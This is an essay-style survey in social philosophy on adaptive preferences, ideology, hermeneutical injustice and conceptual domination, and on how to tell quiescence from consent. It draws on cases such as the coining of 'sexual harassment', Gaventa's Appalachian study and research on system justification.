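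The obvious way to test whether a preference has adapted to a missing option is to make that option available. If the fox eats the grapes once he has a ladder, his distaste probably depended on being unable to reach them. If he still declines, he may really dislike grapes, although a preference can also outlast its cause. Adaptation is harder to tell from prudence while the option is missing. The philosopher Serene Khader, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, opposes Nussbaum's approach and treats oppressed people as making reasonable choices among poor options. A woman who stays with a violent husband may detest the violence but have nowhere else to live, in which case her preferences have not adapted.

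Some adaptation may also be sensible. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference shows whether it is. This test works well for the injured runner, who can look back and approve of her new interest. It would have worked less well for Nussbaum's villagers before the programme, because they would have judged their preferences by the same ideas of health that were in question.

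### Shared tools for acting together

The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that an ideology is a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgements that misrepresent society and thereby support injustice. If people accept harmful arrangements because of such beliefs, correcting the beliefs might end their acceptance. Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, replies that the same ideology can influence people on both sides of a disagreement. Suppose two students argue about whether a classmate is "slutty". Only one of them can be right by the standards of the concept, but both are using it to judge her, so settling the argument would leave the concept in place.

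Haslanger therefore locates ideology in the publicly available tools, such as concepts, symbols, stories and default assumptions, that people use to think and to coordinate with each other. She calls these tools together a cultural technē, which becomes an ideology when it sustains injustice or prevents people from recognising what is valuable. The tools also shape material things. People can treat an ear of corn as food, merchandise or a religious symbol, and each treatment calls for different behaviour. If a company pays well for corn to make ethanol, farmers may sell to it and come to see corn differently. Haslanger (2023) describes people, material conditions and social meanings as interacting in loops.

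Such loops can make an ideological belief true. Because most caregivers are women, it can look reasonable to give deadline-driven jobs to men. Women without such jobs are then the obvious people to provide care, and this pattern is evidence for the belief that caring is mostly women's work.

Haslanger also explains why somebody might take part in a practice she detests. People depend on each other, so even bad terms of cooperation are often better than none, and others may punish a person who departs from them. A person's compliance is therefore weak evidence of what she believes or wants. Nobody needs to have designed the practice. *Giving Flesh to Culture* objects that Haslanger portrays people as too passive in relation to their culture. Haslanger does, however, allow for people who notice that their practices conflict. Women who work both inside and outside the home, for example, often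 see from each setting how the other could be better.

An injustice that continued unchanged after the shared tools had changed would be evidence against Haslanger's account, since force or money would then explain it better. She argues against Shelby by pointing out that racial injustice has persisted through large changes in common beliefs. A critic could use the same fact against her unless she can show that the tools stayed much the same while the beliefs changed. To show this, she would need a way to identify the tools separately from the injustice they are supposed to explain.

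### One couple's housework

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described a couple she called Nancy and Evan Holt in *The Second Shift* (1989), a study of families in which both parents had jobs. Nancy wanted Evan to do half of the housework and childcare. He resisted, often by forgetting, and their quarrels threatened the marriage. Eventually they agreed that Nancy would take care of the upstairs, which contained the kitchen, living room, bedrooms and bathrooms, and Evan would take care of the downstairs, which was the garage. Evan also looked after the dog. Nancy came to describe this as a fair division.

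Elster's account fits well, because Nancy gave up wanting an equal share after failing to get one. But on Khader's approach, she may have known exactly how unequal the arrangement was and judged that keeping the marriage mattered more. One could tell these explanations apart by seeing what she did if Evan sincerely offered to do half.

Haslanger would look at how the couple measured sharing. If they counted floors, each had taken half, but if they had counted hours, the inequality would have been obvious. She would also point out that when employers expect fathers to stay late and schools call mothers first, a couple who both want equality may still slip into the usual pattern.

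Gramsci's account fits Nancy's case awkwardly, because he expects people to be more critical in their actions than in their words, whereas Nancy argued for equality but ended up doing most of the work. His account would better fit a housewife who says she does not work, yet plans her day like a job and organises a childcare rota with her neighbours.

The Holts had argued about the division of housework for years, so it was not a matter of doxa for them either. Bourdieu's concept applies more easily to couples who have never discussed the subject. His idea of symbolic power is relevant to both kinds of couple, because official statisticians count a paid cleaner's work in national income and leave out a wife's. Foucault would ask what experts had taught Nancy to expect of herself, since a woman who judges herself by a standard of the good mother may feel guilty about a dirty kitchen that her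 husband does not notice.

| Account | Why the housework stays unequal | Part played by concepts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramsci | She repeats ideas borrowed from a dominant group | They carry the borrowed view | She disagreed all along and hid it |
| Bourdieu | The question never arises, or official categories settle it | They make the division seem natural | She describes alternatives unprompted |
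| Foucault | She monitors herself by an expert standard | They help to form her idea of herself | Women who never met the standard judge themselves the same way |
| Elster | She stopped wanting what she could not get | Small | She declines an equal share when she could safely have it |
| Nussbaum | She grew up without expecting anything else | They limit what she can think of wanting | She wanted an equal share from the start |
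| Haslanger | Shared expectations make this the easiest way to coordinate | They are among the tools people coordinate with | The tools change and the division does not |

All of these explanations could hold even if nobody, including Evan, intended Nancy to change her mind, but they imply different remedies. A woman who had never thought of housework as work might object once she did. Nancy already had the idea of an equal share and had argued for it and lost, so a new concept would probably have helped her less than Evan cooking would have.

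## How can a missing or altered concept stop people from recognising a wrong?

Nancy Holt had a concept to argue with, but the philosopher Miranda Fricker writes about people whose society has no shared concept for what is happening to them. Fricker (2006) called the harm they suffer hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation) and developed the idea a year later in her book *Epistemic Injustice*.

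### A gap in shared concepts

On Fricker's account, a person suffers hermeneutical injustice when a gap in her society's concepts unfairly leaves her less able to make sense of some important part of her life. One of Fricker's examples is Wendy Sanford, who became depressed after giving birth in the 1960s. Sanford and her husband attributed this to a personal deficiency. Then she came across the term "postpartum depression" at a workshop and began to think of her depression as a medical condition.

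To count as an injustice, the gap has to be unfair as well as harmful. Someone with a disease that doctors have not yet identified also lacks a concept she needs, but she may just be unlucky. *Whose hermeneutical marginalization* explains that Fricker counts a case as an injustice only if it results from the marginalisation of a group to which the person belongs. In Sanford's case the group is women, who had long been kept out of journalism, politics, universities and the law, where people have much influence over which concepts circulate. Such a gap can arise without anyone planning it, so hermeneutical injustice is not necessarily a case of power in Lukes's sense, which requires someone who could have acted differently.

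*Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) distinguishes two forms of this harm, cognitive and communicative. Sanford suffered both, since she failed to recognise her condition for what it was and so could not explain it to anyone else. Another woman might understand her own condition but find that nobody follows her when she talks about it, in which case she suffers only the communicative harm.

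### Carmita Wood and "sexual harassment"

Fricker's best-known case is Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. According to Baker's *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (2005), Wood resigned after the stress of fending off his sexual advances made her physically ill. The state then refused her unemployment benefits. Fricker relies on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller, in which an official asks Wood why she left her job. Wood is ashamed and doesn't know how to describe what happened, so she answers that her reasons were personal.

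Wood asked for help from a Cornell programme where Lin Farley taught a course on women and work. Farley's students had been comparing their experiences since the previous autumn and had found that each of them had left or lost at least one job because of men's behaviour. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, helped Wood appeal, founded a group called Working Women United, and planned a meeting where women would describe what had happened to them. They needed a name for the subject in their publicity and chose "sexual harassment".

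*Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), their press release, contains one of the earliest printed uses of the phrase. In it, Wood objects to "pinching, rubbing, leering" and immoral proposals, calling them as intolerable at work as poor lighting or bad ventilation. Her words are all ordinary, but she used them after the group had formed, so they are weak evidence of what she could have told the official months earlier.

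The press release also describes the refusal differently from Brownmiller. It reports that the state ruled that the harassment and its effects on Wood's health were not good cause for leaving, and called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". The word "personal" may only repeat Wood's own answer. But if the officials ruled on the harassment, they had heard her explanation and rejected it, whereas in Brownmiller's account she could not give one.

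The meeting itself is better evidence about recognition. About 275 women came, and a transcript survives as Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975). Connie Korbel, a friend of Wood's, said she could not remember ever having a job without sexual harassment, and realised this only while listening to Farley's opening speech. Each incident had seemed unimportant by itself. Yet she had recognised some of them as wrong at the time. When a restaurant owner pushed her down on a sofa, she swung at him and swore. A week later she told him what she thought of him in front of his customers and walked out.

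Farley said that she too would once have blamed such cases on isolated nasty men. Neither woman had previously seen the incidents as connected, or as part of the conditions of women's work. Seeing them that way changes whom a woman might blame, since an employer can disown one badly behaved manager more easily than a pattern. Another speaker, Kate Harps, had blamed herself for her boss's persecution because she had once dated him. After hearing the others, she said she was beginning to feel that the fault lay with the men and how work was set up.

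In August 1975 the New York Times covered the meeting in *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work* (Nemy, 1975). Nemy wrote that many women had for years accepted such treatment as a "job hazard". *Ms.* magazine ran a cover story on sexual harassment in November 1977, and television interviews followed. Wood found another job at Cornell, but she writes in *Woman Alone* (1975) that some people she had trusted thought she had made the whole thing up.

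The courts at first acted separately from the campaign. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts ruled on whether such treatment was sex discrimination under the Civil Rights Act, and five said it was not. The first ruling, in a case brought by Paulette Barnes, came in August 1974, before the Ithaca group had coined its term. Three of the five defeats came after the term was coined. Appeal courts began reversing the defeats in 1977, and Baker partly credits the campaign's publicity.

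### Concepts that other people refuse to learn

Barnes did not need the new term to sue. She worked at a federal agency that dealt with race discrimination, and her first complaint alleged discrimination by race as well as sex. Three of the six women who brought the early cases were Black, and Baker argues that knowing about race discrimination helped them extend the concept of discrimination to sexual advances at work.

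Examples like this support an objection that Gaile Pohlhaus, Kristie Dotson and other philosophers have made to Fricker. They think she writes as if a whole society shared one set of concepts. Marginalised groups often develop their own concepts, and more powerful people decline to learn them. Pohlhaus calls this refusal wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Goetze calls the groups' development of their own concepts hermeneutical dissent.

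The objection places the failure in contesting the wrong rather than in recognising it. Barnes had recognised her treatment as discrimination and gone to court, where the judge dismissed her complaint. A course like Farley's might have helped her if she had never thought of it that way. In the early cases, judges described the problem as personal and isolated, and as having nothing to do with gender or employment. Teaching women a concept they already had would not have changed those rulings. Other women might reasonably have concluded that suing was pointless, and kept quiet although they knew they had been wronged.

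A judge who rejected Barnes's claim had not necessarily refused to learn from her, since he could understand exactly what she meant and still think that Congress had not prohibited it. O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, offers one way to tell when rejecting a concept wrongs the speaker. He argues that some concepts are objectively better than others because they support more accurate and informative generalisations, as classing whales with mammals does. If so, a listener cannot excuse himself by saying that he understands a concept but just doesn't think that way. He wrongs the speaker if he rejects her better concept out of prejudice against her group. To show this, a critic needs evidence that the listener had met the concept and rejected it for reasons other than its merits. One sign would be inconsistency with what the listener already accepts. Courts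 had already accepted claims of racial harassment under the same Act, so the judges knew that abuse at work could amount to discrimination, although they may have had honest reasons for treating sexual advances differently.

Some listeners seem to have understood the concept. Lou Edelman, who worked in a corporation's mail room, told a personnel officer that her boss kept putting his hands on her. The officer understood her and replied that what she was saying was very serious. When she next saw him, he silenced her by warning that she would be sued for slander or libel if she told anyone.

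### How people lose a concept they had

A concept can stop being useful to people even after they have gained it. Morgan (2024), in *Hermeneutical disarmament*, describes how this happens when a word changes its meaning and no other word replaces it as well. People become less able to understand or communicate what the word once helped them express. Most changes of meaning do no such harm. For example, "meat" once meant food in general, but people can still express that meaning with "food".

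One of his main examples is "emotional labour". Arlie Hochschild, who described the Holts, coined the term for work in which employees manage their own feelings to produce feelings in customers. For example, a flight attendant has to stay friendly with a hostile passenger and may be told to feel friendly too. Popular writers now apply the term to housework, keeping up family ties and other tasks that fall mostly on women. Morgan imagines a worker called Bella who knows only this newer sense. She finds it hard to be pleasant to rude customers. Because she thinks of pleasantness as good manners rather than work, she concludes that she is not suited to the job and never joins her colleagues in asking for better pay.

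"Gaslighting" comes from the 1938 play *Gas Light*. The University of Leeds' *Language change harms ability to communicate and understand* explains that the husband in the play tries to convince his wife that she is imagining the lamps dimming. The word came to mean a form of abuse that makes people doubt their own grasp of reality, but many people now use it for any lie. If a woman says that her partner gaslights her, her friends may therefore think he merely lies. "Woke" began among Black Americans in the era of legal segregation and meant being alert to racist injustice and the danger of violence. It later came to cover progressive opinions in general and is now often an insult.

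Morgan thinks people probably changed the meaning of "emotional labour" by accident, but that some changes are deliberate. "Libertarian" once referred to anarchists who opposed private property. The economist Murray Rothbard, who defended private property, wrote with satisfaction that his side had "captured a crucial word from the enemy". He also complained that the left had earlier taken "liberal" from his side.

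Morgan thinks some disarmament is good. Gay and transgender people have reclaimed "queer", which has made it less useful as a slur. Extending "marriage" to same-sex couples gave them recognition, but it deprived some opponents of a convenient word for a union they consider uniquely valuable. Morgan welcomes both changes. He accepts that people will classify such cases according to their own ethical beliefs, so showing that a concept has weakened does not show that anybody has done wrong. The wider sense of "emotional labour" has benefits too, since Nancy Holt could have used it to describe her evenings. Morgan would have preferred a new term for her situation, leaving the old one to flight attendants.

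Morgan's evidence is strongest for the change in meaning. His claim that people understand less as a result rests mostly on what one would expect, because Bella is an invented example and he doesn't measure what real service workers understand. People can also manage with a word that has two senses if the context makes clear which one is meant. A researcher could test the claim by asking service workers who know only the newer sense of "emotional labour" to explain why their work tires them, and comparing their answers with those of similar workers who know the original sense.

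### Definitions that serve an interest

Matthew Shields (2021) points out in *Conceptual Domination* that many people who argue for a definition have motives other than finding the best one, though philosophers who study conceptual engineering tend to assume otherwise. He defines conceptual domination as speakers exploiting institutions, or their authority within them, to impose a way of using a concept because it serves interests unrelated or hostile to inquiry. Someone who sincerely argues for a terrible definition is not a dominator in this sense.

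Since dominators will usually claim to be sincere, Shields suggests four kinds of evidence:

- Their reasoning is markedly poor.
- They use their authority to settle the dispute.
- They avoid defending their view to other people qualified to judge it.
- They conceal the interests that may lie behind it.

None of these is conclusive alone. An organisation may have good reason to exclude people, as when cell biologists define cell death without consulting the public. Domination requires excluding people who are entitled to a say.

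His opening case is a memo that Jay Bybee of the United States Justice Department signed in August 2002. American policy prohibited torture, but the memo held that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. The legal scholar David Luban told Congress that the department seemed to have worked backwards in its memos from a decision to approve waterboarding. The memos left out a case in which a court had upheld the convictions of law officers for waterboarding prisoners. The department also settled the question in private. Bybee said that he had given honest advice in good faith. Shields answers that people can be wrong about their own motives. That is true, but it means a sincere person can do little to clear himself except show how he reasons and whom he consults.

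The memo caused outrage when it leaked in 2004. Much of the public had evidently not adopted its definition, but the department could still give interrogators the legal permission they wanted without persuading anyone else. A redefinition can therefore defeat a complaint even if everyone outside the institution still recognises the wrong.

Shields's second case could also have affected what victims noticed. In a pyramid scheme, members make money by recruiting others, so those who join late lose money. American courts have treated a lack of customers outside a company's own network as a sign of a pyramid scheme. A 2017 bill in Congress, drafted with help from lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies, defined a pyramid scheme as one that pays people for recruiting rather than for sales to "ultimate users", but it counted the company's own distributors as ultimate users. A company that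 sold nothing to outsiders could therefore have passed as legitimate. A distributor who lost her savings in such a company might still have felt cheated, or she might have accepted that the business was sound and concluded that she was bad at selling.

Shields reports that a sponsor of the bill and an academic supporter defended it in the press without disclosing their financial links to the industry. He finds the record on willingness to face critics mixed, because the head of the industry's lobbying group did answer reporters' challenges at length.

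### Five ways a concept can fail

To help people object, a concept has to work at all five links, from supply to persistence. In the cases so far, the concept was missing (Sanford), diluted ("emotional labour") or redefined (the memo and the bill). Two more mechanisms work without changing the concept's meaning.

One way is euphemism, in which a milder phrase puts the conduct into a more harmless category. The women in Ithaca had grown up with the phrase "playing the game", which Farley and her colleagues considered putting on their posters. It meant knowing how to flirt and how to turn a man down without hurting his pride. A woman who thinks of her boss's advances as a game can know everything he does and still ask herself only whether she is playing it well.

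The other is loss of credibility, in which a word discredits the person who uses it or the person it describes. *Conceptual Engineering, Conceptual Domination, and the Case of Conspiracy Theories* (Shields, 2023) discusses Husting and Orr's analysis of how the New York Times used "conspiracy theory" and related phrases. They argue that calling someone a conspiracy theorist shuts her out of the debate, whether or not she has alleged a conspiracy, because she has to defend herself instead of getting an answer. Men at an Ithaca factory turned "sexual harassment" into a joke within hours, at the expense of anyone who used the phrase seriously. Denise Rush, a union committeewoman there, said that on the day activists leafleted the factory for the meeting, the men shouted "that's sexual harassment" whenever anybody did anything, and laughed.

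| Mechanism | Link it breaks | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Supply, and so recognition | People start to object once they learn the concept, though their risks and the facts they know stay the same |
| Dilution | Persistence | People who learn the word in its wider sense are worse at spotting or explaining the original cases |
| Redefinition | Contest, and recognition if people adopt the new definition | Complaints about the same conduct begin to fail, or people stop thinking it wrong |
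| Euphemism | Recognition | People who know the same details judge the conduct less harshly under the milder phrase |
| Loss of credibility | Uptake and contest | People avoid the word, or a complaint gets a worse hearing with it than without it |

It is especially hard to show that a missing concept kept people from recognising a wrong, because people seldom learn a concept in isolation. The women at the Ithaca meeting found allies and a sympathetic audience on the same afternoon that they heard the new term. As with Nussbaum's villagers, being among supportive people may have mattered more than learning the concept.

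### Can people manage with ordinary words?

A missing or altered concept would matter much less if people could describe a wrong in several ordinary words, and the record from the 1970s suggests that they often could. The new term itself combined two words that everybody already knew. Edelman repeatedly told her boss to stop touching her, and once drew a line around herself and said that everything inside it was hers. In August 1976, an anti-harassment group in Massachusetts surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's organisations. Every one that replied had received calls about sexual assault connected with work, though none had a programme to deal with it.

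One of Morgan's replies to this objection is that a substitute may lose part of the meaning. "Alert to racial injustice" does not convey, as "woke" did, that becoming alert is like waking up. This loss is fairly small for somebody who wants to report a wrong. Morgan quotes the linguist Tony Thorne to show that people have lost the word, but Thorne says that they have gone back to explaining what they believe. They can evidently still do this, although it takes longer.

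He is more persuasive about effort. A description takes time, and the listener may not wait for the end. A short, familiar term would have helped Wood when a claims official wanted a reason for the file. Such terms also take work to establish. More than two years passed between the Ithaca press release and the *Ms.* cover story, and a campaign that loses its word may have to do that work again. This extra time and work make a wrong harder to contest rather than harder to notice, since the speaker already knows what she wants to say.

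Morgan's last reply is that some people cannot describe a wrong because they never acquired the concept, rather than because they lack a word. Korbel could have described any of her bosses in detail, but she did not connect the incidents for years, until Farley's speech about a pattern led her to. By Sauvigné's account, the founders saw the pattern when they compared experiences, before they had a name for it. The name then helped them to tell other people. Surveys that ask people both what has happened to them and what they call it can separate the experience from the word better than these recollections do.

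Sanford is a harder case for the objection. She used ordinary words to describe her misery as a "personal deficiency", but that description was wrong. A woman who says that her boss put his hand on her has already described most of the wrong, and a listener needs no special concept to object. Sanford could have described her misery just as fully without giving any hint of its cause. Similarly, a miner could tell a doctor in plain English that he was breathless without either of them mentioning the dust.

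## How can anyone tell misled acquiescence from real consent?

A miner who never mentions his breathing to a doctor may be content with his life. He may also be afraid of losing his job, convinced that complaining is useless, or unaware that the dust is making him ill. His silence alone does not show which is true. Political scientists use "quiescence" to mean the absence of protest among people who appear disadvantaged. Anyone who attributes quiescence to power over people's beliefs or concepts has to show that contentment, fear and resignation do not explain it just as well.

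Asking people whether they accept their situation gives only limited evidence of whether they really consent. *The Legitimacy Puzzle* (Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel, 2017) reports that in many countries without democracy, large parts of the population believe they have it. Someone in such a country who tells an interviewer that it is democratic may be afraid to say otherwise, or may know little about how her government works. She may also define democracy as something her government does provide, such as order or rising wages. Her answer is then sincere, and whether anyone has misled her depends on how she came to define it that way.

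### Who says what people really want?

Nelson Polsby, the pluralist who distrusted talk of "real" interests, also objected to how researchers choose which non-events to explain. Countless things fail to happen in any town, so a researcher has to decide which of them matter. Polsby would count only outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get. Without that restriction, a researcher can pick a reform she favours herself and treat its absence as a sign of power. Nothing residents do could then prove her wrong, because she can take their demands for the reform as confirmation and blame any rejection of it on false consciousness, a mistaken view of their own position that helps to keep them in it.

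The idea of real interests also carries a political danger, since someone who claims to know other people's real interests may feel entitled to overrule those people. The theorist David West, quoted on the blog Social Theory Applied, thought that Lukes's analysis preserves the outlook people use to justify paternalism. He proposed instead to judge the process by which people form their interests. On his definition, A has power over B if A intrudes on that process in B. An analyst who follows West can ask whether the company hid a miner's X-rays or punished men who asked questions, without having to decide what the miner ought to want. But parents and teachers also affect how children form their interests, so she still needs a view about which influences count as intrusions.

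Lukes's test is how people respond to a chance to leave a subordinate position, and caste is one of his examples. If Indians at the bottom of the caste order had fully accepted their place, few would have tried to leave it. But low-ranking castes adopted the customs of higher ones to claim a better rank, and many Dalits, whom other Hindus treated as untouchable, converted to religions that promised equality. In 1956, several hundred thousand followed the politician B. R. Ambedkar into Buddhism. The conversions are better evidence against consent than the borrowed customs, because people who want their caste to rank higher may still think castes should be ranked.

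In the second edition of *Power*, Lukes also answers the charge that it is arrogant to speak of false consciousness. He says that analysts can do so without claiming special access to the truth, because they are only recognising that some people can mislead others, for example by censoring news or making an arrangement look natural. People can be wrong about one thing without being wrong about everything, and pointing out their mistake does not give anyone the right to decide for them.

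This answer is convincing on matters of fact. We don't need a theory of a patient's real interests to say that a doctor misled her by hiding a diagnosis. The answer is less convincing where people know the facts but classify them in a way the analyst dislikes. Polsby's objection still applies there, unless the analyst says beforehand what would persuade her that their consent is real.

### Complaints the powerful do not hear

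James Scott thinks scholars have overestimated how much quiescence there is to explain. In the late 1970s he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia where farmers had begun to hire combine harvesters, which took away much of the work that poor villagers relied on. Among themselves, the poor called the rich stingy and proud. Some stole rice, and groups of women quietly put off planting for farmers who had used the machines. But because the poor were mostly polite to the rich, a visitor who stayed for a day would probably have thought the village contented.

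Scott (1990), in *Domination and the arts of resistance*, calls what the weak and the powerful say in each other's presence the public transcript, and what the weak say when the powerful can't hear them the hidden transcript. Chantraine (2008), in *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, a French review of the book, explains that Scott sees people who live under tyranny less as believing its ideology than as keeping quiet in public.

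Scott separates two versions of the claim that false consciousness keeps people quiet. In the thick version, subordinates believe that the social order is just. In the thin version, they believe only that it is inevitable, so they resign themselves to it. Scott rejects the thick version except in unusual conditions. Young men may accept the rule of their elders, for instance, because they expect to become elders themselves. People may also come to believe what their rulers tell them if the rulers isolate and watch them so closely that they can't talk freely to anybody. He finds the thin version more plausible but still exaggerated, because people who have never seen a different order can imagine their own turned upside down, as they often have in carnivals and folk tales.

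Scott's evidence is a strong reason not to infer belief from polite behaviour. But people who dissent in private may not recognise everything that is wrong. The Malaysian villagers complained mostly that the rich were neglecting a traditional duty to be generous, and someone can make that complaint without objecting to how a few families came to own so much of the land. Hidden transcripts are also not limited to the oppressed. In *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, an interview in The Conversation, Scott says that they exist in every layer of a group and that ordinary politeness often misrepresents people's opinions. Someone who grumbles in private is therefore hiding an opinion, but may still accept the arrangement as a whole.

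### Beliefs that unite the people at the top

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner made a different argument against the thick version in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They agreed that societies often have dominant ideas but held that these mainly bind the dominant class together. In medieval Europe, for example, Catholic teaching on marriage mattered a great deal to landowning families, who needed undisputed heirs to keep their estates intact. Peasants had little land to pass on, and the church had few means of teaching them its doctrines in any detail. Schools and mass media later made it much easier to reach everybody, but the three sociologists argued that the ruling ideas had become less coherent by then. They thought most people comply because they need to earn a living, and sometimes because they fear force.

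If this is right, surveys should show that people near the top of a society believe in its fairness more than people near the bottom do. Workers who have kept quiet should also object more readily once they have savings or another job to go to, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Pretending to agree

The economist Timur Kuran describes people who, expecting social pressure, publicly express preferences they do not hold. He calls this preference falsification. Such a person will join an open protest only once a large enough share of others has joined, and Kuran calls that share her threshold.

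In an example from 1991, he imagines ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests regardless, which makes 10 per cent of the group, but everybody else needs at least 20 per cent, so the protest stops there. Suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20 becomes slightly bolder and needs only 10. She joins, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the other. That makes 30 per cent and brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Before the protest, an observer would have seen almost no difference between the two groups.

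Kuran used this model to explain why communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed so suddenly in 1989. In a survey soon afterwards, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. A sudden revolt after years of calm is weak evidence that people have acquired new beliefs or concepts, because they may have held the same private opinions all along.

A list experiment reduces the pressure on respondents to lie. Researchers show half of a random sample a list of three politicians and ask how many of them the respondent supports, without asking which. The other half sees the same list with one sensitive name added. If the averages are 1.2 and 2.0, about 80 per cent of people support the added politician, though no individual has revealed her opinion. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated that about 80 per cent of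 Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of what people said when interviewers asked directly. Fear of the interviewer evidently did not account for most of his support. But a list experiment cannot show whether respondents formed a sincere opinion by judging his record fairly or by trusting state television.

Kuran also describes how fear in one generation can lead to ignorance in the next. If parents hide an objection for long enough, their children may never hear it and may not think of it themselves. The children would then keep quiet because they lack the concept, whereas their parents kept quiet out of fear.

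### An Appalachian valley

John Gaventa, who studied under Lukes, tried to separate these explanations by spending years on a single place, the Clear Fork Valley on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper about his work, describes the American Association as a multinational corporation that held most of the valley's land and coal. In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) asked why people living with such glaring inequality seldom rebelled, and under what conditions they did.

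Like Lukes, he required both a mechanism and evidence of what people would have done without it. He also partly answered Polsby by adopting the rule that a researcher who finds neither must conclude that the people consent, perhaps because their values differ from hers.

Gaventa compared the valley at different times. In the late 1880s the company, then British, bought up the land from mountain farmers, few of whom resisted. In the early 1930s miners in the area went on strike, some of them under a Communist-led union, despite hunger, evictions and armed guards. The strike failed, and the valley became quiet again. A fatalistic mountain culture, which many writers had blamed for the region's passivity, would hardly have produced such a strike, so Gaventa looked instead at what had happened to people who protested.

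He also compared the valley with other coalfields in the same period. In 1969, the year of the black lung strike in West Virginia, the reformer Joseph Yablonski ran against Tony Boyle, the autocratic president of the miners' union. Miners in the union district that included the valley voted overwhelmingly for Boyle. They worked in dust and danger like miners elsewhere, so bad conditions alone could not explain why some miners rebelled and others stayed loyal.

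Gaventa then traced how the union's leaders might have produced this loyalty. They controlled the pensions and medical cards that many families needed, and the newspaper in which miners read about union affairs. Some were willing to use violence. Three weeks after the vote, gunmen recruited by district officials murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. Affection for John L. Lewis, the union's former president and Boyle's mentor, mattered too. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, recalls that many of the homes he visited had pictures of popular heroes on the wall, Lewis among them.

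Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, summarizes the history using Lukes's three dimensions of power. Elites won decisions about resources, then used their position to keep important issues off the agenda, and over time instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance. In the book, he explains how one stage can lead to the next. People who lose repeatedly stop trying, so they get little practice in politics and have fewer chances to form their own views.

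Finally, Gaventa watched what people did when they had a better chance of success. Two large community organisations, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky, grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. By his account, they began as small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled, and went on to fight destructive mining and unequal taxation.

This response is good evidence that the earlier silence was not simple contentment, since people who were satisfied with who owned the land would probably not have organised when they learned the details. It is much weaker evidence about concepts, because residents gained facts and allies together, as the women in Ithaca had, and the facts about ownership alone could explain their anger about taxes. Gaventa, a would-be activist at the time, took part in some of this work, so he helped cause the change he was observing.

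The sense of powerlessness may also have been accurate. A miner who expected another strike to fail in 1933 was probably right, and nobody had to deceive him into thinking so. His resignation would become a mistake only if it continued after the conditions that caused it had ended. One could test for this by asking people, years after a company had lost its power over them, whether they still thought protest was hopeless. The Clear Fork Valley would not provide a clean test, though, because new forms of power emerged there as coal declined, while old ones remained, as Gaventa and Schwartzman found in *Power and Just Transitions*.

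Scott criticised Gaventa for concentrating on quiescence, because people may have hidden their resistance from him as well as from the company. Scott would instead ask why subordinate groups so often act as if they could change their situation, when a sober reading of history suggests that they can't. Gaventa has since been impressed by dozens of examples of organising in the valley that he had missed in his earlier research or that emerged later. But he still asks both questions, because researchers may overlook resistance when they look for quiescence, and may exaggerate what small local groups achieve when they look for resistance.

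Election results are a poor substitute for this kind of local knowledge. About 80 per cent of voters in the four counties around the valley chose Donald Trump in 2016. Nobody could have inferred from that vote that groups in the same region were using sit-ins against mountaintop mining.

### Do disadvantaged people defend the system?

Psychologists have tested a more general version of the thick claim on hundreds of thousands of people. In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, the idea that people want to see the society they depend on as fair, just as they want to think well of themselves and their own group. *Précis for A Theory of System Justification* (Jost, 2021) begins with Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century law student who wondered why whole nations submit to a tyrant who has only the power they give him.

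These wishes all agree for a privileged person but conflict for a disadvantaged one, because if society is fair, her group may deserve its position. In 2003, Jost and colleagues argued that disadvantaged people sometimes resolve the conflict by defending the system more strongly than privileged people do. Psychologists now call this the status–legitimacy hypothesis. In one of the team's American surveys, people on low incomes were more likely than others to believe that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

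Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used data on 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey to test whether low-status people consider the social system more legitimate than high-status people do. On average, they usually considered it less legitimate, or the difference was practically zero. Jost's group had expected the effect to be strongest in unequal societies with extensive civil liberties, where poor people might feel more responsible for their own position. Brandt found weak evidence for this at best, and some of his results showed the opposite.

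For *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) then collected new answers from 12,788 people in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social status and rated how fair their society was and how much they trusted its institutions. People on the top rung gave ratings that were higher than those from the bottom rung by about 15 per cent of the scale. The researchers examined eight factors that might have reversed this pattern, including inequality and people's attachment to their own class, and none did. However, most of the samples were university students, and the average participant chose a rung just above the middle, so the study probably included few very poor people.

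*A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used data from 24,009 people in 42 countries. People of higher socioeconomic status again defended the system more. So did people on both the left and the right when the party they favoured was in power, which suggests they were partly judging how well the system served them.

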